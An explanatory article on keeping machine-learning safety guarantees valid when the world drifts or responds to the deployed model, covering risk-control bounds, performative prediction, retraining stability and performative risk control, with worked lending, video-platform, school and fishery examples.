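# Safe learning when the deployment world changes in response to the AI itself

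## What does a safety guarantee assume about the world?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Before such a program approves loans, drives a car or recommends treatments, its developers test it. From the tests they can sometimes derive a safety guarantee, which is a statement that a measured risk stays below a chosen limit with a stated probability, under stated assumptions about the world. The world may change after the tests, either on its own, as when prices rise or machines wear out, or in reaction to the program, because people adjust to the systems that judge them. Safe learning under change is the study of how much of a guarantee still holds after such changes. Computer scientists and statisticians have supplied most of its mathematics. Much of the practical experience comes from managers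 of fisheries, forests and rivers, who have worked since the 1970s with systems that change in response to being managed.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment about a lender that approves some loans without human review. A model estimates the probability that each applicant will fall seriously behind on payments. If the estimate is below a threshold, the lender approves the loan automatically; otherwise a person reviews the application. A rule like this, which determines what the system does from what it observes, is called a *policy*, and using it on real applicants is called *deployment*. Each application then gets a *loss*: 1 if the system approved someone who went on to fall seriously behind, and 0 otherwise. The *risk* is the expected average loss over the people who will actually apply. Raising the threshold approves more people automatically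 but increases the risk. Approving nobody automatically would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also make the model useless to the lender.

### The form of a guarantee

The lender cannot measure its risk directly, because the risk concerns people who have yet to apply. What it has is a set of test cases, old applications whose outcomes it knows. From these it tries to establish a statement of the form

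P(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

or in words, the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 minus δ. The lender picks both numbers. Li and colleagues set α at 0.3 and δ at 0.1. A limit of 0.3 sounds lax, but half the applicants in their data had fallen seriously behind, so approving everybody would have produced a risk of about 0.5.

The probability in this statement refers to the random choice of test cases. If a lender repeated the procedure many times with fresh test cases, at most one try in ten would produce a threshold that is too risky. Even when the guarantee holds, individual loans still go bad, and because the risk is an average, some group of applicants may fare much worse than average.

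*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had earlier developed guarantees of the same form for models that return a set of possible answers. *COIN* (2025) extends them to question answering by foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This form of guarantee applies to such different models because it doesn't depend on how a model works inside. It holds even if the model is bad, but the lender then ends up with a very strict threshold.

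### A worked example

Suppose the lender fixes a threshold, runs it on 2,000 old applications and finds that 500 of them have a loss of 1. The measured loss is 0.25. How far could the true average lie from that? Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1, and n test cases, the version that Li and colleagues use gives a margin of

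√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.1, the logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Dividing by 4,000 gives 0.00075, and the square root of that is about 0.027. So the lender can guarantee, with probability at least 0.9, that the true average is no higher than 0.277, which is under the limit of 0.3.

The 2 inside the logarithm is there because the bound covers errors in both directions. A lender needs to guard only against underestimating its risk, so it can use the one-sided version in Bates and colleagues, which drops the 2 and reduces the margin to 0.024. Both papers recommend sharper inequalities than Hoeffding's for actual use, but Hoeffding's is short enough to write on one line.

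A real lender would search for the most generous threshold that passes the test rather than fix one in advance. Choosing a threshold after seeing the data usually invalidates a statistical guarantee, but this one still holds if the lender starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it until the test first fails. Risk only goes up as the threshold loosens, so to finish above the limit, the lender would have to pass the exact point where the risk equals α. That requires the test to be wrong at that one point, which happens with probability at most δ.

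Now follow the 0.25 through the argument:

1. The 2,000 test cases have an average loss of 0.25. This is arithmetic.
2. The population that supplied the test cases has an expected loss of at most 0.277, with probability 0.9. This is Hoeffding's inequality, and it needs independent cases and a bounded loss.
3. The applicants who arrive after deployment have an expected loss of at most 0.277. This needs them to come from the same distribution as the test cases.

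The lender can derive the second line from the first by mathematics alone, but needs an assumption about the world to derive the third from the second.

If the assumption fails, how much the guarantee weakens depends on how far apart the two distributions are. A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot differ between two distributions by more than this distance, a standard result that *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses to measure how much a guarantee weakens. If the new applicants are at a distance of 0.05 from the old ones, the lender's ceiling rises from 0.277 to 0.327, and the guarantee at 0.3 no longer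 holds. More testing would not restore it, because even 200,000 test cases would only shrink the margin to about 0.003 and leave the 0.05 unchanged. The lender will also rarely know the distance, which the same paper calls impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities of both distributions.

### Passive, active and hybrid change

The distributions can differ for various reasons, which *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal et al., 2020) sorts by what drives the change. The survey covers reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

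Passive change comes from forces outside the system. A recession, for example, makes borrowers fall behind on their loans regardless of what any one lender does. Formally, the next state of the world depends on its current state and not on what the system did.

Active change comes from the system's own past actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a robot that does one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running is quicker and earns 10, but it wears the motors and lowers all later rewards, for walking and running alike, by a small fraction. If that fraction is 5%, then after five days of running, a run earns about 7.7, less than the 8 the robot would still earn by walking if it had always walked. But running is still the better choice on the sixth day, because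 walking with worn motors would earn only 6.2. A method built for passive change assumes the wear would have happened whatever the robot did, so it chooses running every day and makes the damage worse.

Such a method also draws the wrong conclusion from its past data. If the robot mostly ran in the past, its running made the reward for walking fall as well. A forecast that extends this trend will wrongly predict that the reward will keep falling even if the robot switches to walking.

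Hybrid change combines the two. A population's health changes as hospitals open and close, and also because of the treatments doctors made available in earlier years. The lender faces both kinds of change when a recession arrives while applicants are working out what the model rewards and rearranging their finances to suit it. Researchers call the study of models that alter the data they predict *performative prediction*. Khetarpal and colleagues judge hybrid change the most representative of many real applications, but find that a clear majority of experiments in their field assume passive change.

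This mismatch matters a good deal for a safety guarantee. A lender can, in principle, learn about passive change by watching the economy before it deploys anything. It cannot learn about active change from old applications, however many it has, because nobody responds to a threshold that does not exist yet. Testing again after deployment helps, but the new data show only how people respond to the current threshold, not how they would respond to the next one.

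### Choosing under a limit

The robot's choices today affect its options tomorrow. The usual formal description of such problems is a decision process. At each step, the system observes the *state* of the world, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the world moves to a new state according to some rule of probability. The system looks for a policy that earns the most reward over time. A constrained decision process adds a *cost* and a limit on its expected total. The system then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while staying under that limit. For the robot, the reward could be finished tasks and the cost could be motor wear. For the lender, the reward could be interest earned and the cost could be bad loans.

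If we instead subtracted the cost from the reward, a profitable enough day would justify any amount of wear, which is not what people usually mean by a safety limit.

The standard version of this model applies the lender's assumption to sequences of choices. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model assumes an action in a given state always has the same distribution of consequences. Safety methods built on the model make the same assumption. When the consequences shift, an unchanged policy that kept its cost under the limit last year may exceed the limit this year.

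### Why every guarantee needs some limit on change

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues explain why a useful guarantee must assume something about how the world can change. If the world can change arbitrarily between today and the day the guarantee covers, a policy's performance on that day can take any value between the worst and best possible outcomes, regardless of the data collected so far. The lender's risk next year could be anywhere from 0 to 1, whether it has 2,000 test cases or two million. The only upper bound it could safely promise is 1, which is worthless because risk can never exceed 1.

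So somebody has to assume a limit, and the choice of limit decides how much the guarantee is worth. An obvious candidate is to say that the world changes only a little at a time. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues work out what this buys in a decision process, and the answer is disappointing. Suppose the rewards stay put and only the rule for moving between states changes. Let *e* be the most it can change from one run of the task to the next, R the largest reward in a single step, and γ the discount factor, the weight that each step's reward carries relative to the one before it. Then a policy's performance can move, per run, by as much as

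γ R *e* / (1 − γ)²

With ordinary values of γ = 0.99, R = 1 and *e* = 0.001, the formula gives 9.9. Total performance in this case can only lie between −100 and 100, so after 21 runs the bound excludes nothing, even though the world changes by only a thousandth at a time. The paper gives an example in which performance moves by the full amount, so this is not a result of loose algebra.

Their own remedy is to assume that performance follows a smooth trend, which a forecaster can extend. The system replaces a trusted policy with a new one only if the pessimistic forecast for the new policy exceeds the optimistic forecast for the old. This assumption suits gradual change, such as a fading battery, but not sudden change, such as damage to a robot that falls down the stairs. It also requires the change to be passive, meaning that the system's own actions don't affect it. Chandak, Shankar and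 colleagues drop that last requirement and assume instead that the way things change stays fixed. For example, a robot's motors wear out, but a day of running always does the same kind of damage. Other researchers assume a *variation budget*, a cap on the total amount of change over the whole learning period, whether the change happens slowly or all at once.

Conformal prediction methods attach to each prediction a set of answers meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. A theorem in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) shows that this probability is at least 1 − 2α minus twice the average total variation distance between the earlier data and the new case. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to the drift, and a small drift lowers it only slightly. With α at 0.05, the minimum probability is 90% with no drift and 86% with an average distance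 of 0.02.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, give older data less weight and find that the loss of coverage stays small if the drift per step is small. After an abrupt break, the loss becomes small again once enough new data have come in. The guarantee is therefore weakest just after the break, when a user would most want it. These calculations also treat the data points as independent. That assumption is less plausible when the system itself changes the world, because later cases then depend on what the system did with earlier ones.

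### The same problem in a fishery

Ecologists ran into this difficulty from the other side. *Adaptive management* means managing a natural resource so that decisions also reduce uncertainty about how the resource responds. The ecologist C. S. Holling and a group of colleagues set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), the book in which, by Holling and Sundstrom's account in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (2015), the term first appeared. The word "adaptive" had come to Holling on a flight home from a workshop in Venezuela. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who had worked with Holling, developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) and argued that people find out how much harvesting a population can bear mainly by managing it, and much less by basic research. Walters also separated active adaptive management,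 which varies policy on purpose in order to learn, from the passive kind, which follows the current best guess and updates it. (The labels describe the manager's strategy and are unrelated to active and passive change in the world.)

A fishery manager who sets a catch quota faces much the same problem as the lender after deployment. To set a safe quota, the manager needs to know how many young fish a stock of a given size will produce. Walters holds that nobody can predict this relationship for a particular population from ecological principles, so managers have to learn it from the results of fishing. But fishing alters the stock. In the foreword to a summary of Walters's book, Holling notes that the stock's age structure and genetic make-up change, and that species that interact with it disappear while new ones emerge. An estimate from ten years ago therefore describes a population that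 harvesting has since changed. The climate and the ocean vary as well, so the change is hybrid.

The fishing fleet responds too. Walters describes harvesting as a predator-prey system and complains that researchers tend to study only the prey, though "the predators do not sit still either". Good catches lead people to invest in more boats, and a quota that was cautious for the old fleet may be hard to enforce on the larger one.

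*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of Holling's book from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, describes how spraying saved Canadian forests from an insect, the spruce budworm, but left them more vulnerable to later outbreaks. It lists the belief that effective management produces stable conditions as one of the myths of management.

In *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare the two fields and find that both address nearly the same problem of how to observe a state, act, observe the result and improve the policy. The fields differ enormously in how much experience they can learn from. One reinforcement learning program they discuss learned to play 49 Atari video games from millions of simulated decisions, and it could restart a game after losing. A fishery manager usually has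 one stock with one history, and sets the quota perhaps once a year.

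## Does retraining settle down when a model changes its own data?

When a deployed model starts making more mistakes, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. That often works if something outside the model caused the mistakes. If the model caused them by changing the data, the retrained model will change the data again. For instance, a lender whose model rates an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A model trained on those defaults would rate similar applicants as riskier still. Retraining could eventually settle on a model that fits the data it produces, or it could swing back and forth or diverge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out conditions under which retraining settles.

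### Stable and optimal models

Training adjusts a list of numbers, the model's *parameters*, usually written θ. The *distribution map* D maps θ to the data the world produces once that model is deployed. For the lender, D(θ) describes the people who would apply under model θ, the finances they would report and whether they would repay. The lender gets samples from D(θ) only for the models it has deployed.

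A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the people it makes predictions about. That leaves two reasonable meanings of "best":

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.
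- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces.

Retraining stops when it reaches a stable model, because training on the data that model produces returns the same model. A stable model performs best on its own data, but it is optimal only if no alternative would perform better on the data that alternative would itself produce.

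Economists worried about such feedback long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey, *Performative Prediction*. In 1976 Robert Lucas made a related objection, now called the Lucas critique, to the models that governments used to compare policies. Those models were fitted to people's behaviour under past policies, but people might behave differently once they expected a new one. In computer science the closest forerunner is *strategic classification*, a game in which an institution announces a classifier and people then change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction, in which the optimal model is the one that best anticipates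 people's responses. Their framework also covers responses that involve no gaming, such as when drivers all take the route a navigation system recommends and so congest it, an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

### A one-number example

Suppose a video platform has to choose a single number θ, the amount of cooking videos it puts in people's feeds. Let z be the amount people want. The platform earns zθ and pays costs of θ²/2, so its loss is

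−zθ + θ²/2

and a negative loss is a profit. If z were fixed, the best choice would be θ = z. But people who see cooking videos acquire a taste for them, so z = 1 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the response.

To retrain, the platform observes z and sets θ equal to it. If ε = 0.25 and the platform starts with no cooking videos, people want 1, so the platform shows 1. Now they want 1.25, so it shows 1.25. The next value is 1.3125, and the platform eventually settles at 1.333, where people want the amount it already shows.

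Another model would be more profitable than this stable one. Substituting z = 1 + 0.25θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −θ + θ²/4, which reaches its minimum of −1 at θ = 2, compared with −0.889 at the stable model. The platform would gain by showing people more than they want, because doing so would increase how much they want.

The platform can't discover this by retraining, and if it found the gain by luck, retraining would undo it. At θ = 2 people want 1.5, and on that data a model of 1.5 appears to lower the loss from −1 to −1.125. But once the platform deploys that model, demand falls to 1.375 and the loss rises to −0.938. Each further round also appears to lower the loss slightly but raises it after deployment, until the model is back at 1.333.

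With ε = 1.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on without limit. A stable model exists at −2, but retraining moves away from it, and a platform can't show a negative number of videos. The loss keeps improving, from −2 to −8.75 to −27.3 to −74.1, so a platform that tracked only its loss would think things were going well. In practice, the number of hours in a day would limit the growth.

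### Why retraining settles when the response is weak

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants to compare how strongly the data respond to the model with how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from the minimum.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change with the deployed model. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε*d* apart. Distance between distributions here means the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The total variation distance from the previous section would be unsuitable because it ignores how close outcomes are. Platforms with θ = 1 and θ = 1.1 face demands of 1.25 and 1.275, and the total variation distance between these would already be at its maximum.

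The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if it is bowl-shaped and its slope changes by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. It is *β-smooth* if moving a data point by one unit changes the loss's slope by at most β.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the platform example, γ and β are both 1, so the threshold is ε = 1.

The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. If they start a distance *d* apart, their data are at most ε*d* apart, and that difference changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βε*d*. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of the expected loss on its own data. At the first model's minimum, the slope of its own loss is zero, so the slope of the second model's loss is at most βε*d*. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the second model's minimum is at most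 βε*d*/γ away. The retrained models are therefore at most ρ*d* apart, where ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, every round reduces the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was, so repeated retraining converges. There also can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged instead of bringing them closer together.

With ρ = 0.25, five rounds of retraining bring the platform a thousand times closer to the stable model. With ρ = 0.99, the same progress could take 688 rounds, or 57 years of monthly retraining.

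None of the conditions can simply be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss of βyθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the data are a single point at y = εθ. The loss is lowest at θ = −1 if y is even slightly positive, and at θ = 1 if y is slightly negative. Unless θ starts at exactly 0, retraining moves it back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. This happens because the loss is a straight line in θ, so a tiny change in the data can move the model from one end of its range to the other.

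That seems to be a problem for neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids it by measuring distances between models' predictions instead. Common losses are convex in the predictions, and people usually respond to predictions, not parameters. Retraining then gets at least close to a stable model, provided the data respond smoothly under a stricter measure of distance. This measure requires all models to produce data over the same range of possibilities. The platform example doesn't meet this requirement, because each θ puts demand at a different point.

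### Responses that jump

Sensitivity rules out sudden jumps in the data, but people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that one can read as a traffic forecast, θ, between 0 and 1. If the forecast is below ½, everyone takes the road and it is jammed (an outcome of 1). If it is ½ or more, everyone stays away and the road is clear (an outcome of 0). The loss is the squared error. Retraining from 0 makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable, and the optimal one, ½, is always off by ½.

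In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed when a public forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument using a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, its curve runs from the left edge to the right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. In the traffic example, the curve jumps over the diagonal at ½.

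There is some evidence of such jumps in practice. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for pupils in grades 6 to 9, calculated from more than 40 features, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of this system, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025), as evidence that the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Pupils on the side marked for help are more likely to graduate. Schools may well have helped those pupils, but the department issued no guidelines for acting on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what schools did, so it is hard to say what caused the jump.

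Farina and Perdomo conclude that decisions based on cutoffs make the distribution map discontinuous, which seems too strong as a general rule. If pupils' scores are well spread out, a small change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the population's data change only a little. The problem is worst when many people have nearly the same score, or when everyone responds to one forecast, as the drivers do.

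### Stable models when the response is strong

Retraining is only one way to look for a stable model. In the platform example with ε = 1.5, retraining diverged, but simple algebra gives the stable model at −2. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is probably no efficient way to find a stable model in general. Its hard cases use the platform's loss and a linear response, but with many parameters instead of one. If the parameters could take any value, a stable model could be found by solving a set of linear equations. When each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1 and ρ is above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Computer scientists think it unlikely that any efficient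 algorithm can do that.

Finding a stable model can be hard because the world's response can be built from any continuous rule T that turns one list of numbers into another. Deploying model θ could produce data that lie a small step from θ toward T(θ). With the platform's loss, retraining moves the model to the data, so the model stays where it is only if T(θ) = θ. A method that always found a stable model could therefore find a fixed point of any such rule, and finding an equilibrium of a game is a problem of this kind. Because the step can be small, the difficulty arises even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

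These are worst cases, built from deliberately difficult responses, and the population facing a particular bank or school may be much easier to deal with. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that works very slightly past the boundary at ρ = 1, by an amount that depends on how precise the answer has to be.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer pick a model at random from a collection each time it makes a prediction. Such a *mixture* is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces. In the traffic example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.5. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0. The mixture's average squared error is 0.255. The best fixed forecast for those outcomes, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25, so the mixture is about 0.005 away from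 being stable. Moving the lower forecast closer to 0.5 shrinks this gap.

To find such mixtures, they use *no-regret* learners, whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. One such learner retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. For traffic, this means forecasting the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½ instead of swinging between the extremes.

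Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such a learner has deployed is approximately stable, however people respond, as long as the loss is bounded. This follows from the learner's guarantee of low regret, which means that it does nearly as well as any fixed model on the data that arrived. Each batch came from the model deployed at the time, so the pooled data are, apart from random error, the data that the mixture produces. Low regret is therefore equivalent to the mixture being nearly stable.

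This still requires a no-regret learner, and the efficient ones they use rely on convex losses. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a nonconvex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

The second paper also addresses how many deployments are needed. With online gradient descent, a standard no-regret method, guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller for convex losses takes about a hundred times as many deployments. A large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. The new algorithm needs a number roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision, so each tenfold improvement adds about the same number of deployments. If the response is weak enough for ρ to be at most 1, the developer can also average the parameters of the resulting mixture into a single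 stable model.

If a school or lender used a mixture, two identical people could get different predictions because of a random draw. A hospital or court could find that hard to defend.

### Drift and response together

All of this leaves out passive change. To cover the hybrid case, Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round *t* as a blend:

(1 − α) D(θ) + α P

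The share α of the data comes from a distribution P that the model does not affect, and both α and P may change from round to round. Retraining now behaves well if ε is below γ / ((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share in any round. If the model does not affect at least half the data in every round, retraining can tolerate a response twice as strong as before.

Retraining diverged on the platform with ε = 1.5. If half the viewers instead want 1 regardless of what they see, average demand is 1 + 0.75θ and retraining settles at 4. If those unresponsive viewers later want 2, the stable model moves from 4 to 6. The same change would have moved the best model by only 0.5 if nobody had responded to the feed, so the feedback makes the effect of the drift four times as large. A developer who saw the model move by 2 could easily overestimate how much the outside world had changed.

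Because the stable model keeps moving, Lee and Zrnic add up how much more performative risk retraining incurs than each round's stable model. Their upper bound on this total grows with the total distance the stable model moves, much as guarantees under a variation budget grow with the total change. They also simulated credit scoring, using records of 30,000 people and an assumed rule for how applicants adjust their features. When the outside part of the data changed at random each round, retraining did better the faster that part faded. When the outside part stayed fixed, retraining did better the larger it was. So unresponsive people help steady the process only if they aren't drifting much themselves.

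### What stability does not promise

A stable model can harm people and still look faultless in the data it helps produce. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin can be adapted to a school. Suppose one group of pupils has a 70% chance of graduating and another has a 30% chance when the school predicts 50% for everybody. Teachers treat pupils according to the predictions, so each percentage point above or below 50 in a prediction raises or lowers the pupil's real chance by a fifth of a point. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both are exactly right. But one in twenty pupils in the weaker group now fails to graduate because of the model, and new data would only confirm its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

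The optimal model would make matters worse for those pupils. It predicts 83% and 17%, while the real chances become 77% and 23%. These predictions are less accurate as probabilities, yet the expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*. The model lowers its performative risk by shifting the data in a way that reduces the loss, whereas in *learning* it does so by fitting the present data better. The platform that raises θ from 1.333 to 2 loses 0.222 on its present viewers and gains 0.333 by changing what they want. Whether that change is good for the viewers depends on things the loss doesn't measure.

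A stable model may be poor even by the developer's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If the platform keeps θ between 0 and 2, this limit is 1 and the actual gap is 0.667. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the response gets stronger. Suppose people want cooking videos only because they have been shown them, so that z = 0.75θ. Since ε is below 1, retraining still converges, cutting θ by a quarter each round so that it approaches zero. At zero the platform earns nothing, while any other choice of θ would earn θ²/4. Retraining has therefore converged to the worst available model, and the limit on the gap is now 3, which is wider than the whole range of allowed θ.

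This happens because retraining ignores any part of the loss that the model can't affect while the data stay fixed. If the platform only wanted to forecast demand and measured its loss by squared error, retraining would pass through the same models, but each stable model would be optimal, with zero error. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds a similar divide in a simple regression problem, where retraining reaches the optimum if people's responses move only the average of the data but misses it if they also change the spread.

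A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and seeing whether retraining on that data returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether the model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. A stable model's performative risk can still be high. Performative risk control and some work on performative reinforcement learning address the separate problem of keeping that risk below a chosen limit.

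In the basic distribution map, the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to cases where the data depend on every model deployed so far. In these cases, a no-regret learner does about as well as any fixed model would have done on the data that actually arrived. A fishery manager could meet that standard while depleting the stock, because the standard compares quotas only on the depleted stock, not on the larger stock that lower quotas would have left.

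## Can a safety limit hold while the world responds?

A lender that automatically approves applicants who score below a threshold can't test a new threshold in advance if applicants will react to it. But it can start from a threshold that is certain to be safe and loosen it in steps too small for any reaction to push the risk over the limit. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called performative risk control and proved a guarantee for it. The procedure changes only the threshold and never retrains the model.

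### Loosening the threshold step by step

The lender starts with a threshold of 0, which approves nobody automatically and therefore carries no risk. It then repeats the following:

1. Collect a batch of cases while the current threshold is in use.
2. Work out what the average loss on those cases would have been under each more generous threshold.
3. Move to the most generous threshold that satisfies

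measured loss + sampling margin + τ × (size of the move) ≤ α

4. Stop if the move was smaller than a minimum chosen beforehand.

The sampling margin allows for a batch that is unrepresentative by chance, and the term with τ allows for people's reactions to the new threshold. The batch describes people who were responding to the old threshold, and the new one may change who applies and what finances they report. The lender chooses τ, which is how much extra risk to allow for per unit change in the threshold.

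This allowance is large enough if τ is at least the true sensitivity. Li and colleagues define sensitivity here in terms of losses, not raw data. It limits how far the distribution of losses can shift, in earth mover's distance, for each unit by which the threshold moves. Two distributions' averages can't differ by more than that distance. A move of size *s* therefore adds at most the sensitivity times *s* to the risk that the old batch would suggest. The lender has already checked that the risk on the old data is at most α − τ*s*. After people react, the risk is at most

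α − (τ − sensitivity) × *s*

which is no higher than α as long as τ is at least the sensitivity. If τ is smaller, the same formula gives a ceiling above the limit.

Suppose the lender has 2,000 cases, a limit of 0.3, a sampling margin of 0.027 and a τ of 1.5. Assume the measured loss stays at 0.25 for slightly more generous thresholds, though it would normally rise a little. Moving the threshold by 0.01 gives 0.25 + 0.027 + 0.015 = 0.292, which passes, but moving it by 0.02 gives 0.307, which fails. The largest move that passes is about 0.015. If the true sensitivity were 3, that move could raise the risk to 0.322, and the lender would find out only when the loans went bad.

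The margin of 0.027 covers only a single move. For all the moves to be safe together with probability 0.9, the lender has to divide δ by the largest number of moves it might make. If it allows for 100 moves, the Hoeffding margin grows to 0.044. The move of 0.01 then fails, and the largest that passes is about 0.004. Ten times as many cases per batch would cut the margin to 0.014 and allow a move of 0.024. If the batches are too small for the precision the lender wants, the procedure returns the starting threshold, which is safe but brings no improvement.

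More cases don't help the lender choose τ. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to estimate a plausible range and choosing a τ high enough to cover it. The lender could also watch how its risk changed over the first few moves. This can prove that τ is too low, but not that it is high enough, because later moves may provoke stronger reactions. For example, once most loans are automatic, it may become worthwhile for brokers to coach applicants on how to pass.

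The theorem also treats the distribution map as fixed, so a recession between two batches would add risk that τ does not cover. And it requires the lender to know how every case turned out. But at the starting threshold, human reviewers see all the applications, and the lender never learns whether the people they reject would have repaid. Those are probably the riskiest applicants, so the measured loss would be too low.

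### The credit-scoring simulation

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public set of credit records with known outcomes. They used 2,000 cases per batch, a limit of 0.3 and a δ of 0.1, and aimed for a final risk of at least 0.218 to keep the result from being needlessly strict. The simulated applicants lowered their predicted probability of default by 0.3 whenever this would put them under the threshold, but their real chance of defaulting stayed the same. From this rule, Li and colleagues calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38.

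The procedure kept the risk under the limit when τ was above 1.38, as the theorem guarantees, and also at some smaller values, including 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At τ = 1, almost no runs ended outside the target range, although the guarantee allows one in ten to do so. The failure rate did not exceed one in ten until τ was somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. One reason the procedure worked below 1.38 is that this value covers the worst reaction between any two thresholds, and the reactions in an actual run may be milder.

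So the procedure was more cautious than necessary in this case. But a real lender would not know that 0.5 was enough, and it couldn't calculate the 1.38 either. Li and colleagues could calculate it only because they had specified the applicants' behaviour themselves.

An average can hide rare but large losses, so Li and colleagues also give a version that limits the average of the worst 10% of losses. The required τ is then ten times the sensitivity, because a shift concentrated in the worst tenth of cases changes their average ten times as much as it changes the overall average. They tested this version on a population in which only 6.4% of people fell seriously behind. That lowered the sensitivity to 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. They also raised the batch size to 10,000, because the great majority of cases had no loss and didn't help set the threshold.

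### Controlling the long-run average instead

A developer who has no idea of the sensitivity can still control something weaker. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021 for methods that return a set of possible answers. After each case, the method checks whether its set contained the true answer. If it missed, the next set is wider. If it didn't, the next set is slightly narrower. Formally, the method keeps a working error level *a* and updates it by

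new *a* = old *a* + η (α − miss)

where α is the target error rate, η is a step size, and "miss" is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

With a target of 10% and a step size η of 0.01, each miss lowers *a* by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance only if one case in ten is a miss. The level *a* also can't move far outside the range 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so *a* rises again, while above 1 the set is empty and always misses, so *a* falls. After T cases, the error rate is therefore within roughly 1/(ηT) of the target, or about one percentage point after 10,000 cases.

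The proof only adds up the updates, so it needs no assumption about where the data come from, and the result holds even if the world drifts, breaks abruptly or reacts to the method. But it applies only to the average error rate. Suppose the method starts with *a* at 0.1 and succeeds 900 times in a row. This raises *a* to 1, and the method could then miss 111 times in a row before the sets became wide enough to prevent further misses. Its error rate over all 1,011 cases would be 11%, close to the target. A hospital would be unlikely to consider those 111 misses minor, and if the harm to patients were permanent, later successes would not make up for it.

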